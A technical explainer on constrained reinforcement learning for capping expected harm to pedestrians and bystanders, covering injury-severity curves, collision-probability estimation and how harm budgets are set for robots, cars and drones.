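# Limiting expected harm to people with constrained reinforcement learning when failure probabilities are wrong

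## What a limit on expected harm asks of a learned planner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts its behaviour according to the score it receives. Engineers use it to train robots, self-driving cars and drones. A score for speed or completed deliveries doesn't account for danger to people near the machine, so designers often add a second number that measures danger and set a limit on it. Researchers call this constrained, or safe, reinforcement learning. The second number can be expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the injury it would cause. Setting a limit on expected harm amounts to a claim about how many people the machine will injure over many trips, and that claim is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate the harm.

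### The decision problem

Suppose a delivery robot shares the pavement with pedestrians. Its *state* at any moment consists of its position, its speed and who is nearby. It takes an *action*, such as speeding up or giving way. The *policy* is the learned rule that chooses an action in each state, often by giving every possible action a probability. Each action yields two numbers, a *reward* that measures how well the task is going and a *cost* that measures danger or damage. Engineers keep the cost separate from the reward so that they can cap the expected total cost at a *budget*, d.

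Add the probabilities that lead from one state to the next, and the result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Solving a CMDP means finding the policy that

maximises E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ d.

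Here r and c are the reward and cost at each step, H is the number of steps in a trip, and E is the average over all sources of randomness, including the policy's random choices and the behaviour of passers-by.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this version, with a plain sum over a trip of fixed length. Many other papers, including *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), use an infinite sum in which a discount factor shrinks later costs. The choice affects whether the budget can be read as injuries per trip. With a discount factor of 0.99, an injury a hundred steps into the trip counts only about 0.37 times as much as one at the start.

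The limit applies to the average over trips. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a budget above zero allows the policy some cost in some cases. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) describes seven common ways to write a safety limit and counts a limit on expected total cost among the most popular. Some of the stricter ones require the cost to stay under its threshold with probability one, either at every step or in total over each trip. If that threshold allowed no risk at all, few robots that move among people could meet it, because a pedestrian can always step out.

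A limit on the average still bounds the risk of a single trip, because the chance of at least one bad event cannot exceed the expected number of such events. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to connect two kinds of limit. With a limit of one expected serious injury per 10,000 trips, the chance that a given trip seriously injures anyone is at most 1 in 10,000.

### Harm as probability times severity

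The simplest cost function gives every collision the same penalty. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, finds two faults in this approach. The penalty is the same for a minor low-speed bump as for a high-speed collision with pedestrians, and a drive full of near misses gets the same score as a careful one if neither ends in a collision.

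Expected harm deals with both faults. For one action and one person nearby,

expected harm = p × h,

where p is the *failure probability*, the chance that the action leads to a collision, and h is the *severity*, the expected injury if the collision happens. Near misses now carry a cost because p is above zero, and fast impacts carry a larger one because h is higher. Over a trip the products add up across steps and people.

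In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) calculate expected harm for a simulated car and for each road user near it. They multiply the probability of a collision by a harm score that rises with impact speed, then combine the products into a cost that also penalises an uneven spread of risk.

Nobody knows p itself. A designer has an estimate, p̂, and training works with p̂, while p determines how many people the robot injures.

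Suppose the robot passes one pedestrian on each trip, either fast or slowly. A fast pass earns a reward of 10 and has an estimated collision probability of 1 in 1,000, and half of fast collisions cause a serious injury. A slow pass earns 6 and has an estimated collision probability of 1 in 10,000, and a tenth of slow collisions cause a serious injury. The budget is one serious injury per 10,000 trips, so d = 0.0001.

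| Way of passing | Reward | p̂ | h (serious injuries per collision) | p̂ × h per trip | Serious injuries per 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 5 |
| Slow | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

A policy that always goes fast overspends the budget five times over. One that always goes slowly uses a tenth of it and gives up four points of reward on every trip. The best policy mixes the two. If x is the share of fast trips, the limit requires

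0.0005x + 0.00001(1 − x) ≤ 0.0001,

which simplifies to 0.00049x ≤ 0.00009, so x can be at most 0.184. The robot goes fast on 18.4% of trips, and its average reward is 10 × 0.184 + 6 × 0.816, or 6.73. Over 10,000 trips that makes about 1,837 fast passes with 0.92 expected serious injuries and 8,163 slow ones with 0.08, which together use up the budget.

The delivery robot in effect tosses a weighted coin before it passes someone. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that a policy without randomness can break a limit that a mix of actions meets exactly. They mention this for problems with several limits, but the delivery robot needs randomness with only one. If its designers ruled out randomness, its best option would be to go slowly every time, for a reward of 6.

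Under the mix, a pedestrian whom the robot passes fast bears fifty times the expected harm of one whom it passes slowly. The budget limits only the total, so it does not account for this difference.

### Why the limit stands apart from the reward

Instead of using the budget, a designer could subtract a penalty for harm from the reward and maximise the result, but choosing the penalty is difficult. Bista (2026) warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may still choose a collision that carries a penalty of 100 if it expects more reward elsewhere.

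For the delivery robot, a penalty of 100 per serious injury lowers the fast pass's score by 0.05 and the slow pass's by 0.001, so the fast pass scores higher on every trip, at 9.95 to 5.999. The two passes tie only at a penalty of 4 ÷ 0.00049, or about 8,163. With a lower penalty, the robot always goes fast and seriously injures five people per 10,000 trips, and with a higher one it always goes slowly. At the tie, every mix of the two passes scores the same, so even the right penalty does not single out the 18.4% mix.

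Published rewards for driving suggest that designers do not arrive at sensible penalties by intuition. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated the crash rates that such rewards implicitly allow. By their estimate, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States would be acceptable under even the most risk-averse reward.

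Li and Okhrin's reward, before the separate harm cost is added, has the same weakness. It gives the car 25 points for arriving and deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. With only those two terms, and not the points for speed and progress, setting out has a higher expected reward than staying put whenever the chance of hitting someone is below 62.5%. The harm cost is meant to stop the car from accepting such a risk in order to arrive.

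The usual way to find a better penalty is trial and error, which can be frustrating. In one test by Achiam and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot, a fixed penalty of 1 led to massive costs, while a penalty of 5 produced policies that never earned any reward.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position* that, in general, a penalty coefficient sets how the task trades off against the requirement, but not the level that the requirement reaches. The designer therefore has to train, measure, adjust the coefficient and train again. In an example they reproduce, finding a suitable penalty for removing half of a neural network's parameters took seven full training runs.

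Sometimes no penalty weight gives the solution to the constrained problem. A simple example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. The penalised version, cos x + c sin x, has its minimum at one end of the range whatever the value of c. It therefore either breaks the limit, at x = π/2, or meets it but makes cos x as large as possible, at x = 0.

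Accountability is another argument for a limit on expected harm, and probably the strongest one where people can get hurt. Raising the limit from one serious injury per 10,000 trips to two visibly changes what the operator allows, while lowering a penalty coefficient looks like routine tuning. Outsiders can also check the result against the stated limit.

A limit still has drawbacks. Ramirez and colleagues accept that constrained problems can be hard to solve, that a limit which holds on training data may fail on new data, and that penalties suit soft preferences well enough. The policy also gets no extra reward for keeping expected harm below the limit. The robot's best policy causes as much expected harm as the limit allows, whereas a high enough penalty would have kept it slow. Many algorithms still subtract a penalty for harm from the reward during training, but they adjust its weight,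 called a multiplier, until the policy meets the limit. The designer chooses the permitted amount of harm, which has a meaning outside the computer, and the algorithm sets the multiplier.

### When a probability counts as right

Testing whether an estimate of 1 in 1,000 is correct takes many cases, because on a single trip the robot either hits someone or does not. An estimator is *calibrated* if its estimates match observed frequencies, so that events given a probability of 1% happen about 1% of the time. The table below uses invented figures for 121,000 simulated passes, grouped by the collision probability that an estimator gave beforehand.

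| Predicted probability | Passes | Collisions | Observed frequency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 98 | 0.098% | Calibrated |
| 1% | 20,000 | 420 | 2.1% | Understated risk |
| 10% | 1,000 | 52 | 5.2% | Overstated risk |

*Understated risk* means the estimate is below the true probability, and *overstated risk* means it is above. The words "overconfident" and "underconfident" are ambiguous here because an overconfident estimator can rate a pass as either safer or more dangerous than it is.

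An estimator can be calibrated over all cases together and still be wrong about each action. Suppose half of the robot's test passes are fast and half slow, with true collision probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001. An estimator that gives every pass a probability of 0.00055 is calibrated on that test, because collisions occur at that rate overall. But it is useless for choosing a speed, because it gives fast and slow passes the same probability. Enforcing a harm limit requires estimates that are calibrated for each action separately, in the situations where the policy takes it.

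### Where the probabilities enter

A failure probability can enter a CMDP through the risk model that computes the cost, the simulator that generates outcomes, and the learned function that predicts future cost. It is certain to appear as an explicit number only in the risk model.

The risk model takes the current situation and a planned movement, and returns p̂. The cost of the step is p̂ multiplied by h. Li and Okhrin predict each nearby vehicle's position, with a spread around it, and convert the car's distance from that position into a collision probability. The policy can then learn from dangerous situations even if no crash occurs in simulation. But if p̂ is wrong, the cost is wrong too, even when everything else in the simulation is accurate.

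A simulator contains failure probabilities even if nobody wrote them down. If the designer assigns a cost only to collisions, the frequency of collisions in the simulator serves as the estimate of their probability. If simulated pedestrians always walk in a straight line, passing them at speed will look safe, because no child ever turns round. Some systems replace the hand-built simulator with learned dynamics, a model that predicts the next state from past data, and Bista warns that errors in such a model can create "false safety". Adding a separate risk model does not remove the dependence on the simulator, which still determines how often the robot finds itself in a crowd, and so how often the risk model assigns a cost. Li and Okhrin use a risk model to compute the cost and a driving simulator, MetaDrive, loaded with recorded traffic from six American cities, to supply the situations.

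The remaining place is the *cost critic*, a learned function that predicts the total future cost from a given state and action. Training needs one because the cost of an action often comes later. A robot that speeds up towards a blind corner has harmed nobody yet, but the critic's prediction for speeding up should include the expected harm beyond the corner. This prediction combines the probability and severity of every possible later collision into one number, so an engineer can compare it with the total cost of completed trips but cannot read a collision probability off it.

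## Putting a number on harm to people

Expected harm is the failure probability multiplied by the severity h, so an error in h matters as much as a proportionally equal error in the probability. If a risk model puts every severity at half its true value, a policy that uses its full budget will cause twice the expected harm the budget allows, even if the collision probabilities are perfect. Severity is in one respect easier to estimate than failure probability, because police and hospitals record what happens to people hit by vehicles. But designers also face ethical choices that they cannot settle from crash records, such as whether to limit the total risk across people or the risk to each person.

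### From collision speed to injury

Researchers who work on self-driving cars often estimate severity with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from nearly 0 in gentle collisions to nearly 1 in violent ones. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, use one in a planner that chooses a car's path by weighing the risks to everyone nearby:

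H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_a)).

H replaces h and is the severity for one person, on a scale from 0 to 1. Δv is the effective collision speed. The coefficient c₀ sets how fast a collision has to be before injury becomes likely, c₁ sets how steeply the risk rises with speed, and c_a adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact.

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the curve to American crash records. Their H is the probability that a person's worst injury is grade 3 ("serious") or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6. They use one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately excluded age and sex from the planner, and they declined to rank death against lifelong disability.

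The effective collision speed is the sudden change in a person's velocity. For A, who collides with B, it is

Δv_A = [m_B / (m_A + m_B)] × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α),

where m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one party relative to the other, and the fraction in front of it gives most of the jolt to the lighter party. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is crossing its path at 5 km/h. The relative speed is 50.2 km/h. The pedestrian's velocity changes by 47.9 km/h and the car's by only 2.4 km/h.

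For pedestrians, Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted logistic curves to 202 crashes. Their formula takes in the height of the hood's front edge and the pedestrian's age and sex. With these at the sample's averages, it reduces to

risk of serious or fatal injury = 1 / (1 + exp(4.354 − 0.091v)),

where v is the car's speed at impact in km/h. (Using this speed instead of Δv makes little difference when the car is 20 times as heavy as the person.) The risk is 16.5% at 30 km/h and 54.9% at 50 km/h. Anyone who copies numbers from the paper should use the formula, because the discussion puts the risk at 49 km/h at 67%, while the formula gives 53% and the results section 50%.

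These averages combine vehicles with very different risks. For a car of median height, Monfort and Mueller put the risk at 9.4% in a 24 km/h impact and 51.8% at 56 km/h. For a pickup truck, the risks are 10.8% and 90.5%. A designer who used the car's curve for a pickup would therefore underestimate the risk slightly at the lower speed and greatly at the higher one. The sample also excludes everyone aged 15 or younger, so the curve is a poor guide near a school.

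Units are another source of error. Li and Okhrin list c₀ = 4.457 and c₁ = 0.177 for the harm cost of their simulated car, but don't give a unit for speed. For the pedestrian above, these values give a severity of 11% if Δv is in metres per second and 98% if it is in km/h. They state the car's top speed in metres per second, so 11% seems more likely. That is a fifth of the figure from Monfort and Mueller's curve. The coefficients may describe people inside vehicles, since the paper lists a single set for everyone.

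### Flat penalties, squared speed and injury curves

Some designers replace the flat penalty with one that grows with the square of the speed, as kinetic energy does. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, cite this squared relationship as the reason to brake even when a car can no longer stop in time. A third option is to use an injury curve as the penalty. Porav and Newman (2019) do this in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, using a curve for pedestrian deaths, 1 / (1 + exp(6.9 − 0.09v)), that earlier researchers had fitted to German crashes involving 2,127 pedestrians.

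| Penalty | At 30 km/h | At 50 km/h | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, per collision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Speed squared | 900 | 2,500 | 2.8 |
| Risk of serious or fatal injury (Monfort and Mueller) | 16.5% | 54.9% | 3.3 |
| Risk of death (Porav and Newman) | 1.5% | 8.3% | 5.6 |

Under a flat penalty, a 0.9% chance of a collision at 50 km/h scores better than a 1% chance at 30 km/h, although the faster option triples the expected number of serious injuries, from 0.0016 to 0.0049. A penalty based on squared speed ranks the two options correctly, and in this range it is close to the curve for serious injury. However, no one can tell how many injuries a budget of 2,500 (km/h)² allows, so a budget set directly in serious injuries is easier to interpret.

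Between 70 and 90 km/h, the risk of serious or fatal injury rises only from 88% to 98%, but the risk of death more than doubles, from 35% to 77%. A policy penalized only for "serious or worse" injuries therefore gains little by braking from 90 to 70 km/h before an unavoidable impact. Designers of fast vehicles should penalize deaths separately.

Porav and Newman tested whether the shape of the penalty matters in training. They put a simulated car into emergencies with 0.25 to 1.5 seconds left before impact, and trained two policies to brake and steer. One policy received a penalty of 1 for each person in a collision, and the other received a penalty equal to each person's risk according to an injury curve. With half a second left at 20 metres per second, a car that only braked in a straight line had a 5.4% probability of severely injuring a pedestrian. The policy trained with the flat penalty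 reduced this to 2.5%, and the one trained with the injury curve reduced it to 1.1%.

Across 12 combinations of speed and warning time, the injury-curve policy did better for pedestrians in four and worse in one, and both policies brought the risk to zero in the other seven. It did worse in the hardest case, with half a second of warning at 30 metres per second, where it also did worse for people in cars. The results have no error bars, and the test favours the injury-curve policy because Porav and Newman scored both policies with the curves they had used to train it. The experiment supports a modest benefit from penalising severity.

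### Drones

A drone usually endangers people by falling on them, so a road-crash curve doesn't fit it. A natural starting point is the drone's impact energy, ½mv². A 2 kg drone that lands at 15 metres per second carries 225 joules, and at 30 metres per second it carries 900. The designer then needs a lethality curve, which gives the probability that an impact of that energy kills the person struck.

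The number of people below matters as much as the energy:

expected deaths per flight hour = crashes per flight hour × people per m² × area hit in m² × probability of death for each person hit.

In an invented example, a drone crashes once per 1,000 flight hours over a district with 1,000 people in the open per square kilometre, or 0.001 per square metre. If the falling drone sweeps an area of 2 m², a crash hits 0.002 people on average. With a lethality of 0.5, this gives 0.001 deaths per crash, or one death per million flight hours. The crash rate, population density and swept area together give the failure probability p, and the lethality gives the severity h.

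The policy has little control over how often motor failures cause crashes, but it can choose where to fly. A direct route might take 10 minutes over areas with 5,000 people per square kilometre, and a detour along a river might take 15 minutes over areas with 500. The detour raises the chance of a crash by half because it takes longer, but it cuts expected deaths by 85%. This calculation depends on a population map, and a map based on where people live will undercount the people in a market square at noon.

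### Combining the risks to several people

The CMDP needs one cost per step, so the designer has to combine the expected harm to everyone nearby, which first means putting different kinds of injury on the same scale. Pickering and Burnham study a car that must hit either a rigid barrier, which endangers its two occupants, or two pedestrians. They predict how fast the car would hit the pedestrians and how far its front would crumple against the barrier, with 0.59 metres as the border between low and high risk to the occupants. They convert both predictions into a common injury cost, and the car steers towards the lower total. Porav and Newman use probability of death as the common scale. In their formulas, a sudden change of speed of 30 miles per hour gives a car occupant a 3.2% risk, while an impact at 30 miles per hour gives a pedestrian a 7.2% risk.

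A plain sum treats an injury to one person as equal to an injury to any other. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a low total can hide a very high risk to one individual. Their planner combines several rules:

- It averages the expected harm over all road users.
- It averages the differences in expected harm between every pair of people, to encourage equal treatment.
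- It takes the highest severity that anyone would suffer in a collision, whatever the collision's probability, to protect the worst-off. An exponent γ of at least 1 shrinks this number, which would otherwise swamp the others.
- It discounts harm to people who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. The discount never reaches 100%.

Critics of the planner have objected that it takes some of these principles out of context and that the principles can conflict. They can conflict even with just two pedestrians, one on each side of a lane. A car can pass slowly but close to the first pedestrian, or faster and down the middle. The slow pass has a severity of 0.2 and a collision probability of 0.010 for the first pedestrian and 0.001 for the second. The fast pass has a severity of 0.5 and a collision probability of 0.0024 for each pedestrian.

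| Quantity to minimise | Slow and close | Fast and central | Preferred pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected harm | 0.0020 + 0.0002 = 0.0022 | 0.0012 + 0.0012 = 0.0024 | Slow |
| Difference between the two people | 0.0018 | 0 | Fast |
| Highest expected harm to one person | 0.0020 | 0.0012 | Fast |
| Highest severity, ignoring probability | 0.2 | 0.5 | Slow |

Even "protect the worst-off" is ambiguous here. The planner defines the worst-off person as the one who would suffer the worst injury in a collision, and by that definition the car should pass slowly. If the worst-off person is instead the one with the highest expected harm, the car should pass fast.

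Adding the rules together doesn't remove the conflict. With equal weights on the average, the difference and the highest severity, the combined rule selects the slow pass unless the exponent γ exceeds about 9.2, when it selects the fast pass. The choice of γ therefore determines who bears the risk, though few outsiders would notice it.

In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one that minimised only the risk to the car itself. They weighted the rules equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users could not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risk values in each group, their planner reduced the estimated risk to pedestrians and cyclists by more than it raised the risk to the car. But in the simulated accidents, harm to other road users was about the same under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues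 attributed the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The result is therefore better evidence that the planner redistributes estimated risk than that it prevents injuries.

These rules suit a planner that compares several paths at one moment better than they suit a budget. Suppose ten pedestrians each bear an expected harm of 0.001. The sum is 0.01, but the average is 0.001, the same as for a single pedestrian in an otherwise empty street. If the cost is the average, the policy has no reason to avoid crowds, where it can injure ten times as many people at the same cost. Discounting harm to people who are partly responsible for the risk has a similar effect. If the cost counts only half the harm to people who cross against the light, injuring two of them costs the same as injuring one person whose harm is counted in full.

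Adding up risk estimates over time can also count the same harm more than once. A planner may update its estimate every tenth of a second, so a dangerous encounter that lasts two seconds appears in 20 estimates. If each one gives a 1% chance of the same collision, with a severity of 0.5, adding them gives an expected harm of 0.1 instead of 0.005. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid this by taking the highest risk over the planned path rather than the sum. A CMDP adds up costs over the whole trip, so the cost of each step should include only the chance that the collision happens during that step.

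Li and Okhrin trained their agent with cost limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0. Their cost combines average risk, inequality and worst severity, each with a weight of 3.33, so these limits can't be read as numbers of injuries. A designer who wants a limit measured in injuries should add up expected harm over people and steps, and set any fairness rule as a separate limit, such as a cap on the expected harm to any one person.

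### Charging only for injuries that the machine adds

Expected harm also includes injuries that no policy could have prevented. If a pedestrian runs out ten metres ahead of a fast car, even perfect braking leaves a large cost. *Counterfactual harm* leaves out that part. It compares the injury under the chosen action with the injury that the same person would have suffered, in the same circumstances, under a default safe policy. The cost is the excess:

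counterfactual harm = E[max(0, injury under the action − injury under the default)].

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, a pedestrian is ten metres ahead, and the default action is full braking at 5 metres per second squared. Under full braking, the car hits the pedestrian at 17.3 metres per second, or 62 km/h, and the risk of serious or fatal injury is 79% on Monfort and Mueller's curve. If the policy brakes only half as hard, the impact speed is 67 km/h and the risk is 86%. Ordinary expected harm is therefore 0.79 for full braking and 0.86 for half braking. Counterfactual harm is zero for full braking and about 0.07 for half braking, provided that everyone hurt under full braking would also be hurt under half braking.

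The two measures can rank actions differently. Suppose the default gives one pedestrian a 1% chance of serious injury, and a swerve would remove that risk but give a second pedestrian a 0.8% chance. The swerve lowers the total expected harm, but its counterfactual harm is 0.8%, because the second pedestrian would have been safe under the default and the first pedestrian's gain doesn't offset the second's loss. People who think a machine should not endanger a bystander to save someone else will prefer the counterfactual measure, while those who want the fewest injuries will prefer the total.

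A budget on counterfactual harm still gives some control over the total, because an injury can never exceed the default injury plus the excess:

expected harm ≤ expected harm under the default + counterfactual harm.

How well this limit protects people depends on the default action. If the default is to carry on at full speed, the policy can drive dangerously without using up its harm budget. The method also needs an estimate of what would have happened if the machine had acted differently, which nobody can observe. If that estimate overstates the default's risk, the method underestimates the excess harm, and the policy causes more harm than the budget seems to allow.

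### Where the budget comes from

Human driving is the obvious benchmark for a car. Li and Okhrin cite figures of 7,522 pedestrians killed and more than 67,000 injured in the United States in 2022. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so there are about 2.4 pedestrian deaths per billion vehicle miles, and one pedestrian death or injury per 43 million. If each of the delivery robot's trips were a mile long, its seemingly strict budget of one serious injury per 10,000 trips would allow more than 4,000 times that combined rate of death and injury. The true gap is wider, since the human figure includes minor injuries.

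The human average includes motorway miles, where there are hardly any pedestrians, so it is too lenient a benchmark for a motorway vehicle and perhaps too strict for a robot that passes people all day. Cars have also become better at avoiding pedestrians. Monfort and Mueller cite an assessment in which vehicles with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes than vehicles without it. A designer who uses the average driver as the benchmark therefore accepts more harm than one who uses a driver with this equipment.

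Geisslinger and colleagues treat the safety of human drivers as only a first indication of the maximum acceptable risk, because the public expects automated cars to be significantly safer. They don't set this maximum and want all road users to agree on it. Their limit applies to each manoeuvre, such as overtaking a cyclist. If every available path exceeds the limit, the planner ignores speed and comfort and minimises risk. A limit per manoeuvre doesn't cap the total risk of a trip, since 50 manoeuvres at 0.00001 each add up to 0.0005.

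Road-safety experts use another threshold, which limits how severe a collision can be, regardless of how likely it is. They call an impact speed safe if a pedestrian's risk of serious injury is at most 10%. Monfort and Mueller find that the highest safe speed in the United States is 24 km/h, or 15 miles per hour. At 25 miles per hour, a common American limit for residential streets, their formula gives a risk of about a third. The threshold is a sensible rule for setting speed limits where people walk, but it can't serve as a budget, because it is the same for a street with one collision a year and a street with a hundred.

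A harm budget needs a unit, whatever the benchmark. The table below expresses one budget in several units for a robot that travels one mile in 15 minutes and passes 20 people on each trip.

| Unit | Expected serious injuries | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Per trip | 0.0000001 | 1 in 10 million trips |
| Per hour of operation | 0.0000004 | 1 in 2.5 million hours |
| Per person passed | 0.000000005 | 1 in 200 million encounters |
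| Per year, for a resident it passes 1,000 times | 0.000005 | 1 in 200,000 a year |

The figures agree only while the robot's work stays the same. If it moves to a street where it passes 40 people per trip, twice as many as before, a limit per trip requires it to halve the risk to each person, but a limit per person allows the total risk per trip to double.

A limit per hour, a natural choice for aircraft, has a loophole when the policy controls how long it stays out. Suppose a regulator allows one expected death per million flight hours. A half-hour delivery flight with an expected 0.000001 deaths has twice the permitted rate. If the drone then circles over an empty field for another half hour, it meets the limit, although the people on its route are no safer. In a CMDP, a limit of τ deaths per hour becomes

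E[(c₁ − τΔt) + (c₂ − τΔt) + … + (c_H − τΔt)] ≤ 0,

where Δt is the length of a step in hours. Every harmless step lowers the sum, so the policy can earn permission for a dangerous stretch by wasting time. A limit per delivery closes the loophole, and so does counting only the time that the drone spends above people.

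## How the probability of failure is estimated

Whatever unit a harm budget uses, applying it requires an estimate p̂ of the probability of failure for each action the policy might take. Designers can estimate p̂ in several ways, each of which can be wrong by a large factor. For cars and ground robots, p̂ usually comes from a forecast of where nearby people will be over the next few seconds. Drone engineers mostly multiply a failure rate by the number of people below. Designers can also count crashes in a simulator or train a classifier on examples of safe and unsafe behaviour.

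### Collision probability from a predicted position

A forecaster takes a pedestrian's recent path and returns a predicted position for each future moment, together with a spread. The usual form is a two-dimensional Gaussian, a bell-shaped hill of probability that peaks at the predicted mean. If the hill is equally wide in every direction, one standard deviation, σ, describes its spread. The collision probability at time t is the share of the hill that lies over the machine's footprint:

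p_t = ∬ f_t(x, y) dx dy, taken over the footprint,

where f_t is the predicted density. Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, compute this integral for a robot among pedestrians. They cover the robot with two circles of radius 0.325 m and represent each pedestrian by a circle of radius 0.3 m. Two circles touch when their centres are 0.625 m apart, so they integrate over a circle of that radius. Their density can combine several Gaussians, which helps when a pedestrian might either cross or wait.

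The main difficulty is computing the probabilities fast enough. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (Trevisan, Mustafa et al., 2025) describes a planner that compares 400 candidate paths of 20 steps each, so it needs 8,000 collision probabilities per update, and in simulation it updates five times a second. The planner estimates each probability with a Monte Carlo method, which replaces the integral with an average over random points, and it reuses the same points for all 400 paths. Compared with an analytical solution, this approximation wrongly puts the probability below the permitted limit less than 2% of the time.

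Multiplying the density at the robot's centre by the robot's area takes less computation than integration. *Tight Collision Probability for UAV Motion Planning in Uncertain Environment* (2023) describes such methods as efficient but usually subject to large errors. Suppose the predicted mean is at the centre of the circle of radius 0.625 m. With a standard deviation of 3 m, the approximation gives 0.0217 and integration gives 0.0215. With a standard deviation of 0.3 m, integration gives 0.89, but the approximation gives 2.17, which cannot be a probability because it exceeds 1. The approximation is accurate only when the density hardly changes across the robot. Other planners ignore the robot's volume. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) notes that some approximations fall below the true probability and can produce unsafe plans.

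### Several pedestrians at once

If p_i is the probability of hitting pedestrian i, the probability of hitting at least one of n pedestrians is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n),

provided that their movements are independent. Trevisan and colleagues make this assumption. For four pedestrians at 2% each, the formula gives 7.8%. But if the four are friends who always swerve together, the robot hits all of them or none, and the probability of at least one collision is only 2%. If the robot could hit any one of them but never two, the probability would be 8%. For small probabilities, then, assuming independence can greatly overstate the chance of a collision but can hardly understate it.

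A budget on expected harm doesn't require the assumption, because expected values add even when the events aren't independent. The expected number of people hit is 0.08 in all three cases. Only a limit on the chance of any collision requires the joint formula. Mustafa and colleagues instead measure risk as the highest probability over all pedestrians and future steps. Like an average over road users, this measure doesn't rise with the size of a crowd if everyone in it bears the same risk.

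### The shortcut in Li and Okhrin's cost

To estimate the collision probability at each step of the forecast, Li and Okhrin place the other road user at its predicted mean position and check whether its rectangle overlaps the car's. The estimate is zero if the rectangles don't overlap and exp(−D²/2) if they do, where D is the *Mahalanobis distance*, the number of standard deviations between the car's centre and the predicted mean.

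The expression exp(−D²/2) is the probability that the person will be farther from the predicted mean, in standard deviations, than the car's centre is, not the probability of a collision. The table compares this shortcut with integration for a car 4.5 m long and 2 m wide, with the pedestrian treated as a point.

| Predicted mean | Spread σ | Shortcut | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the car's centre | 0.5 m | 1 | 0.95 |
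| At the car's centre | 3 m | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 m to the side of the centre | 0.5 m | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 m to the side of the centre | 1 m | 0 | 0.29 |

With a spread of 3 m, the pedestrian's predicted position is very uncertain. The pedestrian has a 55% chance of being within the car's length and a 26% chance of being within its width. Multiplying these gives a 14% chance of collision, so the shortcut, which treats the collision as certain, overstates the risk sevenfold. In the last row, the predicted position is half a metre outside the car, so the overlap test returns zero although the true chance is 29%.

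An estimate of zero is the more dangerous error, because the car can pass close to a pedestrian's predicted position without adding to its estimated risk. One advantage of expected harm over a flat collision penalty is that it assigns a cost to near misses, but the overlap test removes that cost from many of them. The test may also help explain why Li and Okhrin found that costs stayed near zero for most of training, with occasional spikes. The figures in the table contradict their claim that the method saves computing time without sacrificing reliability.

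A simulation by Trevisan and colleagues shows the risk of relying on mean positions. They sent a robot down a corridor 6 m wide with 12 pedestrians in it. A planner that avoided only the mean predicted positions succeeded in 43 of 100 runs, while the version that used collision probabilities succeeded in 98. The first planner treats a near miss similarly to Li and Okhrin's overlap test, although it is not the same planner as theirs.

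### From one instant to a whole trip

An overlap probability applies to only a single instant of the trip that a budget covers. Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017), in *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, explain that integrating overlap probabilities over three seconds doesn't give the probability of a collision within three seconds, because the result has units of time and grows for as long as the two bodies overlap. Some engineers instead take the highest overlap probability over the period, but this can miss paths on which the other vehicle has already entered the car's outline and left.

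Many planners check a series of points along the path, called waypoints, and combine the results. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) describes two common ways to do this:

- Adding the probabilities gives p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T. The sum is never too low if the waypoints cover every possible collision, but it is exact only if a collision at one waypoint rules out a collision at any other.
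- Multiplying the chances of no collision gives 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T), which is exact if collisions at different waypoints are independent.

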